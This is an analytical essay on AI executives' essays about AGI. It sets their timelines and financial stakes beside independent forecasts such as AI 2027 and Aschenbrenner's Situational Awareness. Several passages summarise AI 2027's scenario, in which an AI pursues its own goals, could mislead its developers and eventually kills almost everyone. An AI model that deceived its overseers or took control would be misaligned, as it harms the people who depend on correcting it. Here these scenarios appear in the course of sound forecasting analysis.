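Altman wrote in "The Intelligence Age" that the path ahead is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) quotes this line and compares the essay with Amodei's. Altman warned that without enough infrastructure, AI would be scarce, countries would fight over it, and mostly rich people would use it. OpenAI needed more chips and electricity than almost any other company, so it would gain directly if governments acted on his warning. Four months after the essay, President Trump endorsed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in data centres.

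Amodei's argument about export controls depends more heavily on a date. The controls can't keep advanced chips from China forever, because China is building its own chip industry. A five-year delay could decide who gets powerful AI first if it arrives within those five years, but would matter much less if it arrived in 2045. His forecast of 2026–2027 therefore makes the controls look crucial.

The export controls Amodei supported would also handicap DeepSeek, one of Anthropic's competitors. He anticipated the suspicion that this was his motive, and wrote that the controls weren't a way to avoid competing with China. Five weeks later, Anthropic's submission to the White House again combined an early date for powerful AI with requests, including tighter controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

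*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that Altman and Amodei both argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian countries do. It adds that OpenAI has cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate how companies use copyrighted material. In that case, OpenAI is using the supposed nearness of AGI to argue against a rule that could cost it a lot of money.

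The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" to the debate and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. This criticism fits Altman's essays better than those of Amodei, who argues in his January 2026 sequel for limited rules on AI now and much stronger ones if clear evidence of danger appears. An early date also doesn't favour any single policy. Max Tegmark, who wants to stop the race to AGI, could cite a 2027 forecast as a reason to stop it immediately.

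### Investors and recruits

An early date for powerful AI is valuable to a company that expects most of its profits in the future. If investors want a return of 20% a year, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 16 cents to them today, and a dollar five years away is worth about 40 cents. Convincing them that the same profits will come five years sooner makes the company worth about two and a half times as much.

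In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that shifting AGI timelines "often reflect funding cycles" and competitive pressure. He uses "deep hype" to mean promises too vague and distant to check, which let companies attract money for longer than ordinary hype would. He also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when it generated at least $100 billion in profits.

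The table sets the essays beside some of their companies' announcements.

| Essay | Published | Company event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Intelligence Age" | 23 September 2024 | OpenAI announces $6.6 billion in funding | 9 days later |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | October 2024 | Amazon announces another $4 billion for Anthropic | About 6 weeks later |
| "Reflections" | 5 January 2025 | OpenAI publishes a plan to restructure its for-profit arm | 9 days earlier |
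| "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" | January 2025 | Anthropic announces $3.5 billion in funding | About 5 weeks later |
| "Three Observations" | 9 February 2025 | OpenAI announces a round of up to $40 billion | About 7 weeks later |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | 10 June 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-pro and cuts the price of o3 by 80% | Same day |
| "Personal Superintelligence" | 30 July 2025 | Meta reports its quarterly results | Same day |
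| "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" | 6 November 2025 | Microsoft launches its superintelligence team | Same day |

An essay's timing doesn't prove why it was published. OpenAI made a major funding or corporate announcement roughly every two months in this period, so an essay published on a random day would usually have fallen within a month of one. If product launches also count, almost any date is close to an announcement. Large funding rounds also take months to negotiate, and newspapers had been reporting on the $6.6 billion round since August 2024, so "The Intelligence Age" can't have started those talks.

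The timing is more informative for the last two essays. Zuckerberg's letter came out hours before Meta's earnings call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*, and companies schedule those calls well in advance. Meta was also asking shareholders to accept total expenses of $114–118 billion for the year. Forrester's *Meta* called the letter a "capstone" on Meta's reinvention from a social media company to a metaverse company and now a superintelligence company. But Fortune asked in the headline of an article by Goldman (2025) why Zuckerberg's pitch felt "so underwhelming".

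Suleyman openly uses his essay to announce Microsoft's new team, and he ends by inviting talented people to apply for jobs there. Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI had limited what he could do, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The two companies had renegotiated it nine days before the essay appeared, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) also links the two events.

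Leaders in mid-2025 had good reason to appeal to researchers as well as investors. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A mission, like money, can attract people who already have plenty of offers. A young researcher who believes superintelligence will arrive within five years also has a reason to join a company now instead of finishing a doctorate.

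### Amodei's reasons for having said little about benefits

Amodei begins "Machines of Loving Grace" by explaining why he and Anthropic had mostly talked about AI's risks. He thought market forces would bring many of the benefits whatever he said, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks, so he could do more good by focusing on them. He also worried that AI companies that talk about amazing benefits can sound like propagandists or seem to want to distract people from the dangers.

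He adds that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for publicly praising an investment you own. He is also put off by AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and by the science-fiction tone of much writing about the future. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need hope as well as fear to motivate them.

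Barkett says Amodei makes a "self-exemption move" by condemning grandiose prophecy and then predicting the end of most disease. He argues that a real qualification narrows the claims that follow it, and that Amodei's opening doesn't. That seems right about the opening but unfair to the whole essay, because Amodei's later doubts do narrow his claims. He calls rapid growth in poor countries a dream scenario and sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy. Barkett also describes "eternal 1991" as Amodei's projection, but Amodei presents it as a hope that depends on democracies winning a difficult contest.

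### Are the essays mostly rhetoric?

Barkett finds that Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays persuade in similar ways. Both distance themselves from hype, present AI as the next stage of human progress, and mention risks but still conclude optimistically. They also make their companies seem indispensable without advertising them. For instance, Altman sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", which makes a series of expensive choices sound like a fact of nature.

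Barkett thinks the essays are signals to investors and regulators, but that this explanation is incomplete. In his view, writing about the future of civilisation also helps the public accept the head of a company as a steward of that future. If so, requiring executives to disclose their financial interests wouldn't solve the problem, because readers would still see them as the natural people to ask about the future. Barkett would prefer public forums in which AI companies had to argue for their interests on equal terms with everyone else.

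Barkett infers from the similarities that the companies' position pushes their leaders towards this style, but two essays are too few to establish that. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made even grander predictions in 2005, a decade before OpenAI existed, so the style may come from the subject as much as from the job. Barkett studied only what the essays say, so can't tell whether they persuaded anyone.

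*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a larger comparison, finds more variety among 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors. It counts statements that treat technology as the best answer to social problems and statements that challenge this view, giving more weight to stronger statements and adjusting for text length. Each text's score is the first total minus the second.

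"The Intelligence Age" scored about 55, the highest of the 14 and far above the average of 13. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" was one of two examples of what Pérez-Urbina calls "benign techno-optimism", which is very hopeful about technology but challenges the idea that it inevitably brings progress and proposes non-technical solutions. A 2023 text by Amodei was the most critical of all. These differences make it harder to treat Altman's and Amodei's essays as versions of the same sales pitch.

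Another of Altman's texts from 2024 scored less than 10. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience and the occasion, and that public texts can't reveal private beliefs. Another weakness is that his scores measure how one-sided a text sounds rather than whether its argument is good. In all 13 texts that acknowledged a risk, the author then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical fix, and each of these responses raises the score. An engineer's report warning that a bridge might collapse would likewise score higher for recommending stronger cables.

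### How promises help to make themselves true

Sociologists studied technological promises long before these essays appeared. Harro van Lente examined them in the early 1990s, and in 2002 researchers founded the Expectations Network to study them. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) sets out the main ideas, chiefly that a public promise can change the future it describes. If enough people believe that a technology is coming, investors fund it, researchers work on it and governments accommodate it, which makes it more likely to arrive.

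Moore's law is the classic example of a prediction that came true partly because many engineers worked to meet it. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and he expected this to continue. Chipmakers came to treat the doubling as a schedule, and a company that planned for slower progress expected to fall behind its rivals.

These effects matter most before a technology has proved its worth. Brown and Michael (2003) note in *A Sociology of Expectations* that investors must keep paying at this stage without yet seeing any practical value. AGI fits this description well. Van Lente notes in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* that most anticipation of new technology is informal and happens outside organised studies of the future. A chief executive's blog post is informal in this sense, but it can still influence where a great deal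 of money goes.

However, belief alone isn't enough to make a promise come true. The Expectations Network observes that early hype often far exceeds what a technology eventually delivers. Belief helps most when the main obstacle is a shortage of money or people. More investment can buy chips for training an AI model, but it can't make a year-long drug trial finish in a month.

Amodei's unemployment forecast could also prove wrong because people took it seriously. He hopes his warning will lead governments to prepare. If they respond by rewarding employers who avoid layoffs, fewer people may lose their jobs.

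A forecaster who controls part of the outcome is also announcing a target. Altman said that agents might arrive in 2025 and change what companies produced. OpenAI could make the first part true by releasing an agent, but it had much less control over other companies' output, and that part of the forecast was less accurate. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was similarly much closer to the truth at Anthropic, which can tell its engineers to use Claude, than at companies where it has no such authority. *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs as fast as Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks* (Fortune, 2026) notes that he misjudged how fast AI would spread to companies outside the industry.

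### Does a financial stake make the dates too early?

The authors' motives matter most when they give no reasons for a forecast. Readers can check Amodei's argument about major discoveries in biology, so it matters little why he wrote it. Altman gives no argument for expecting robots in 2027, so readers have to decide how far to trust him.

Some academics think the predictions are mainly marketing. In Barfield (2025), an AFP report titled *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting says that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He suspects that even their warnings serve this purpose, because a company that calls AI too dangerous for anyone else to run makes people depend on that company.

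The same report cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence against the leaders' dates than it sounds, because AI companies keep changing their methods as well as enlarging their models. AGI could arrive early even if those respondents were right.

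The size of each leader's stake is unclear. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and owns part of it. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, but he has invested in the fusion company Helion, which would benefit from the demand for energy he predicts. His influence and reputation also depend heavily on OpenAI's success.

If a stake pushed leaders towards early dates, they should be too early more often than other people. Benjamin Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts fits this, since company leaders were the only group he found to be mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. But people without a company to promote can evidently make the same mistake, since AI 2027, a scenario from a small nonprofit that doesn't sell AI, was also too early. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had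 run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, offers an explanation that doesn't involve dishonesty. People who are very optimistic about present methods are more likely to work for companies that use them. For example, 20 equally well-informed researchers might each guess a different year for the arrival of AGI, from 2027 to 2046. If the five most optimistic join AI companies, the average guess inside the companies will be 2029, although the average for the whole group is between 2036 and 2037. Agreement among insiders is therefore very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

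A leader who gave away all his shares would still be someone who had chosen to build AGI because he thought it was possible soon, so removing the financial incentive wouldn't remove the bias. The same bias could affect AI 2027, since its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI.

Funding cycles don't explain every early date, either. Belsunces Gonçalves's own list includes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Legg had a company to promote too, but he made that estimate more than a decade before the investment boom that followed ChatGPT.

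Leaders with similar stakes also make different forecasts. In May 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. In the same week, Altman said that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit if people believe that AI is powerful, so this shared interest can't explain why their forecasts differ. They may be appealing to different audiences, or they may hold different views.

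Alarming forecasts can also be bad for business. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while some of them were facing personal attacks (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). A company that only wanted to please customers and regulators would probably not predict unemployment of 10–20%. Amodei's jobs forecast is therefore more likely to be sincere, though it could still be wrong.

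Experts outside the companies may be biased too, if they have built careers on other approaches to AI or worry about looking foolish. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one within a year. Few people who gave that answer can have expected it so soon, though an early solution doesn't refute a 60% chance by 2040.

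### Do insiders know more?

The leaders' strongest defence is that they see AI models before the public does. This probably helped Altman when he forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026. But the advantage is greatest in the few months before a model's release. Amodei's predictions about the 2030s concern AI that nobody has built yet, so he has to extend trends from existing models, as outsiders do.

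The advantage is also limited to AI itself. Fortune found that few of the senior executives its reporter spoke to at Davos in January 2026 agreed with Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs. Those executives know less than he does about the next Claude model, but they know more about how quickly their own companies replace staff and change how they work, which a good forecast about jobs also has to take into account.

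Defenders also point out that leaders back their views with enormous spending, which is some evidence of sincerity, because nobody would build a huge data centre for a technology they thought was worthless. But a company can reasonably spend a lot on something it considers unlikely. If superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion to its owner, a 20% chance of getting it is worth $200 billion, so spending $100 billion makes sense even though the project will probably fail. Companies may also spend because they fear what will happen if a rival builds it first.

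Zuckerberg's record shows that heavy spending can accompany a poor forecast. In *Decoding Zuck's Superintelligence Memo*, Soler traces a series of Zuckerberg's letters setting out grand visions, including one in 2021 that renamed the company Meta and promised massive investment in the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds. Meta then spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual and augmented reality, but by 2025 the metaverse was still far from the successor to the mobile internet that Zuckerberg had predicted. Kersting's remark suggests that spending can also make leaders more confident in public. Once a company has committed the money, its chief executive can't easily say that the returns may be 20 years away.

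### When the boldest forecaster wins

Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic seems to support the claim that they know more, but it could also reflect a habit of predicting rapid progress. When progress beats most forecasts, people with that habit will score well however they arrived at their predictions.

The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* with a rule that predicts a score of 100% on every AI benchmark, regardless of the evidence.

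| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error of the median | Error of "always 100%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 27.4 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 59.3 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 18 points |

The thoughtless rule of always forecasting 100% beats the median forecast on Cybench but loses badly to it on FrontierMath. By September 2026, however, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of that year, so measured against the September score, his forecast was 62 points too low and the rule's was only 6 points too high. The rule did better because AI's score was by then so close to the maximum that no forecast could be much too high.

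Altman and Amodei know far more than an imaginary forecaster who always expects rapid change, but a short run of correct predictions during rapid progress can't show how much their knowledge contributed. Their claims about employment, economic growth and energy would be a better test, because such a forecaster could easily be very wrong about those.

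## How do the essays differ in method from independent scenarios?

AI 2027 sets out a chain of events with dates and numbers, whereas the essays mostly describe where AI will end up and roughly when. This makes the scenario much easier to check, though no more likely to come true. Its authors have published their errors and moved their dates both later and earlier. Amodei's main essay covers what might slow progress once very capable AI exists more fully than AI 2027 does.

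*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues), a scenario published on 3 April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain, so as not to single out a real one. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster. In early 2027 OpenBrain comes close to automating coding, and China steals one of its models. Later that year AI takes over the rest of OpenBrain's research and shows signs of pursuing its own goals. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design and keep control.

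### Point by point

| | Altman's and Amodei's essays | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | A year at the shortest, often a decade | A few months, then single months in 2027 |
| Does each event cause the next? | Sometimes; many predictions stand side by side | Usually |
| Quantities | Few, such as a tenfold yearly fall in price | Revenue, computing power, research speed and more |
| Probabilities | Mostly words such as "may" and "likely" | Numerical forecasts in the supplements, but none for most events in the story |
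| Failure and misuse | The authors acknowledge the risks but mainly describe success | Theft, an arms race and misaligned AI drive the plot |
| Outside review | Amodei thanks seven named people and many colleagues | Feedback from over 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises |
| Authors' power over the outcome | They run companies that build AI | They can only try to persuade others |
| Public record of revisions | Later essays, with no list of what changed | Dated updates and gradings |

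The links between events matter most, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had to explain how the world gets from one step to the next. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, describes one result in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety. The team tried for a while to write an ending in which people slowed AI down for long enough to be confident that it was safe. They couldn't make the politics believable, so in the hopeful ending people get only a few extra months and are somewhat lucky.

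Amodei didn't face this problem in "Machines of Loving Grace", because he set out to describe a good world "if everything goes right". He assumes that AI does what people want, and says that if it doesn't, "we're back to talking about risks". That is a fair way to limit an essay, and in January 2026 he wrote a long one about the risks. But "Machines of Loving Grace" doesn't say how likely the good world is or what people would have to do to reach it.

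The scenario's plot is less closely tied to its supporting models than it looks, and shouldn't be read as their output. Lifland says that the forecasts of computing power went more or less straight into the text. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would then improve, came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes.

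Publishing the models still helped, because other people could find faults in them. Lifland credits one critic, Peter Johnson, with leading him to problems in the timelines model, and says that another, who writes as titotal, made some good points that the team acted on. He rejects titotal's broader argument that this kind of exercise has little value. Critics couldn't check Altman's "a few thousand days" in this way, because he shows no calculation. The scenario's known errors may make it look less reliable than an essay that has no calculation to correct.

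Independent scenarios also differ from one another in method. CFG, a European think tank, began its AI scenarios by listing 25 factors that could shape how AI develops, much as Shell does for energy. This method is meant to produce several contrasting futures. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead started from their best guess and added a second ending later. Readers can therefore ask whether that guess was right, a question that makes less sense for a set of futures that can't all happen.

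### What could a reader check in September 2026?

In AI 2027, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion, so the forecast was more than 40% too low. It would have looked almost exact if it had been for OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was over $40 billion in late August, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

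FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-authored parts of AI 2027, examined how OpenAI could reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027, as it does in the scenario. It concluded that two-thirds of that revenue would have to come from a new business in agents. Anthropic, starting from $65 billion, would need to grow by 54% in about nine months to reach $100 billion.

Readers can check several other parts of the scenario at around the same date. The table gives the judgements that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published in August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

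| In AI 2027 by mid-2026 | The authors' own verdict |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Roughly right; one index gives four months, but may understate the gap |
| China has 12% of the world's computing power for AI | Still a reasonable estimate, though they aren't sure |
| China's government merges its AI projects | Apparently not |
| The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers | Not yet, given what AI agents can do |

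They were most wrong about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, although they now wonder whether it was the right measure.

The essays contain far fewer claims that a reader can check in September 2026 than the scenarios do. Altman forecast novel insights for 2026, which came true, and his forecast of a tenfold fall in prices can be tested at any time. Amodei gave 2026 only as the earliest date for powerful AI. None of the six essays predicts how much an AI company would be earning in September 2026, how far behind China would be or how much faster research would be going.

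Even the scenario's errors are useful. Revenue was higher than it predicted while most measures of AI's abilities were lower, which suggests that customers would pay more for a given level of ability than the authors had assumed. An essay that says only that agents may "materially change the output of companies" is too vague for its errors to be this informative.

### The likeliest year and the middle year

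AI 2027's authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive (their modal year). Their median years, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Many people misread the title as meaning that they expected AGI by 2027.

The modal and median years of a forecast can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% over later decades. The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the chances add up to 47% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030. If a newspaper reported the modal year one month and the median the next, its readers would think the forecaster had added three years, although the forecast had not changed.

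Something similar happened in practice. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers, including the Guardian, for comparing the old modal year with dates based on newer medians. Some also attributed Lifland's figures to Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, because the project's website showed Lifland's by default. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by less than some readers would have gathered. His median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

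The authors are partly to blame for this because they had not displayed their medians prominently, and Lifland accepts that the title encouraged people to fix on the year. The mismatch between the title and their medians was partly accidental. When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was also 2027, and it slipped to 2028 only shortly before they published. Lifland's median was 2031, four years after AGI arrives in the scenario he helped write. In November 2025, the team added a note to the front page to explain the difference.

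The medians for a forecast's two stages also can't simply be added together. Suppose each stage has a two-thirds chance of taking one year and a one-third chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 44%, so the median for the two together is 11 years, not two. Lifland describes the same effect in his own forecasts. His medians for automated coding and for AGI were about three years apart, yet his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

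Amodei's estimate of "7-12 years" for the medical advances also has two stages, and the first uses an early date for powerful AI. Using a median date instead would still tend to give a total that was too early, because a long delay in either stage would be enough to make the advances arrive later than estimated.

### How well has AI 2027 held up?

AI has progressed more slowly than in the scenario, but not by a large factor. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, though this figure depended on how they combined their measures. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, which they preferred to the 75% they got by averaging individual predictions. By August they had settled on a range of 70–90%.

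The February grading contains some clear misses. The authors had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. In the scenario, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They also disclose that a graph published with the scenario was wrong. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at almost exactly the pace their model implied, but at only two-thirds of the pace the graph showed.

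Kokotajlo uses the gradings to correct his forecast. He checks whether events are following the scenario, estimates how fast, and adjusts the remaining dates to match. For example, in the ending where the race continues, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take 49 months, until about mid-2029.

This is a sensible use of a detailed forecast, but stretching the timeline only helps if events follow the same course. If China's government never merges its AI companies, that part of the forecast will be wrong at any speed. The authors also chose the measures and did the grading themselves. Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but he takes the 70–90% figure from the authors, so his praise isn't fully independent confirmation.

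#### Revisions in both directions

Since the scenario appeared, the AI Futures Project has published dated forecasts, gradings and corrections. The milestones change between updates, so the table needs careful reading. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the equivalent for research, an AI the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

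| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, moved up from late 2029 | Moved up by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

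The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August figures are medians with very wide ranges around them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report that Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

In one of the August methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

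The weak point of Kokotajlo's calculation is its starting figure. METR had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although it thought this was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff had given 4 times. Starting from 1.2 would have given a date of about May 2029, and starting from 4 would have given about September 2027. Readers who distrust his estimate can substitute another, which they can't do with Amodei's remark that he "can feel the pace of progress".

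The largest revision came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

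They now give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That description is close to Amodei's definition of powerful AI, and the forecast is similar to his "decent chance" of getting it by January 2028, though he gives no numerical probability. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR was measuring Anthropic, and some of the new forecasts extend trends in data that Anthropic supplied.

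There are other reasons for caution about the November forecast. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In August the authors thought AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario, so either that contribution rose extraordinarily fast in three months or at least one of the estimates was badly off. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so if governments or companies did, its failure to come true by the end of 2027 wouldn't prove it wrong.

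When the evidence is this uncertain, a forecaster who never changed a date would probably be ignoring it, so changing a forecast this often doesn't necessarily make someone unreliable. But readers should be able to see each old forecast beside the new one, and Amodei moved his earliest year without mentioning it.

### Does detail make a story too convincing?

Adding events to a story makes it less likely to be true, because each one also has to happen. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening. Yet a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one because it is easier to picture. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

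AI 2027 acknowledges that being concrete "means depicting one of many possible futures". Lifland, a co-author, says the team aimed to be as plausible as they could at that level of detail. To continue the story, they had to decide on details such as the misaligned AI's goal. Lifland recalls giving the goal they picked a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a realistic story either. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 52%, but an author who always picks the most likely outcome will include none. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more such events, but that critics would then have had more unlikely events to point to.

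AI 2027 was also meant to persuade. Lifland says that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In 2025 the authors said that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Since then they have published a plan for governments, Kokotajlo has testified to a Senate subcommittee, and the November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The authors don't sell AI, but predicting an early date helps them argue for these policies.

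Amodei gives much the same reason for being specific. He expects a definite picture of the future to advance the debate more than a cautious, general one. But a wrong prediction matters less to his essay than to AI 2027, because many of his predictions don't depend on each other. Medicine may eliminate most cancer even if it fails to prevent Alzheimer's disease. If ten separate predictions each have an 80% chance of coming true, about eight of them should.

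More practically, other people can build on a detailed scenario. Ryan Greenblatt compressed the dates in AI 2027 to create checkpoints for Anthropic's forecast, which he couldn't have done with any of the six essays. Lifland had hoped for much more work like this, and for more exciting entries when the project offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

### What happens after AI arrives?

Most of Amodei's essay is about the years after powerful AI arrives, whereas AI 2027 describes 2025 to 2027 in great detail and covers later years only briefly.

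In AI 2027, the "intelligence explosion" of 2027 leads to an "industrial explosion" in 2028 and 2029. AI first directs people to build robots and factories, and the robots then build more of both, in special zones where the American and Chinese governments let them operate freely. Lifland says it is hard to predict how long robots would take to double their numbers. He says of the two years between superintelligence and the AI takeover, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing."

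Amodei's method is stronger here. He asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful, which lets readers examine each field separately. The answer for drug trials may be quite different from the answer for software. The framework will still be useful if powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2040. A reader could also apply it to the robot factories in AI 2027 and ask how long it takes to open a mine or build a chip plant, given that physical steps such as setting concrete take time however intelligent the planners are.

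The scenario deals better with how AI affects its own development. Amodei expects the slowness of the physical world to limit what self-improving AI achieves. That may be right for medicine, where clinical trials take time, but it is much less reassuring about control, because an AI that could outwit its developers could mislead them without waiting for any slow physical process.

Amodei and Lifland are both uncertain about the endings their texts describe. Amodei says he doesn't know if his good world is realistic. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, partly because such an AI would give up very little by leaving people alive.

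### A case between the two kinds

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. In June 2024 he published a series of essays that shares features with both the company leaders' essays and the independent scenarios. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) describes it as a 165-page paper that relies on "lots of speculation and projection", and notes that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. So he had money at stake, but he didn't run a company that could make his forecasts come true by releasing a product.

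Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues in his own voice in *Situational Awareness* and wants democracies to win a race with China. But he derives his main date from published trends, as *AI 2027* partly does. He estimates that the computing power used to train AI grows about threefold a year (half an order of magnitude), and that better algorithms contribute an equal gain. Together these give a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. He adds an allowance for turning chatbots into agents and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

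The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, says that expecting AGI requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph", but its forecast also depends on a comparison with people. The lines measure what goes into AI. To get from there to AGI, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects another jump of the same size. But GPT-4 knew far more than any high-school student and couldn't have held down a student's summer job, so it is hard to say what the next step on such a scale would be. Even so, he gives readers more to argue with than Altman does, because they can accept his trends while rejecting his comparison.

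Because he gave numbers, other people can also check his predictions. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* found that infrastructure investment and efficiency gains were ahead of his predictions and that benchmark results had broadly met them. Governments had responded more slowly than he expected, although his date for a government AGI project, 2027 or 2028, was still to come. The paper judged that AI revenue was falling short of the $100 billion a year he had predicted for mid-2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that figure between them, so his prediction was too optimistic only if he meant a single company.
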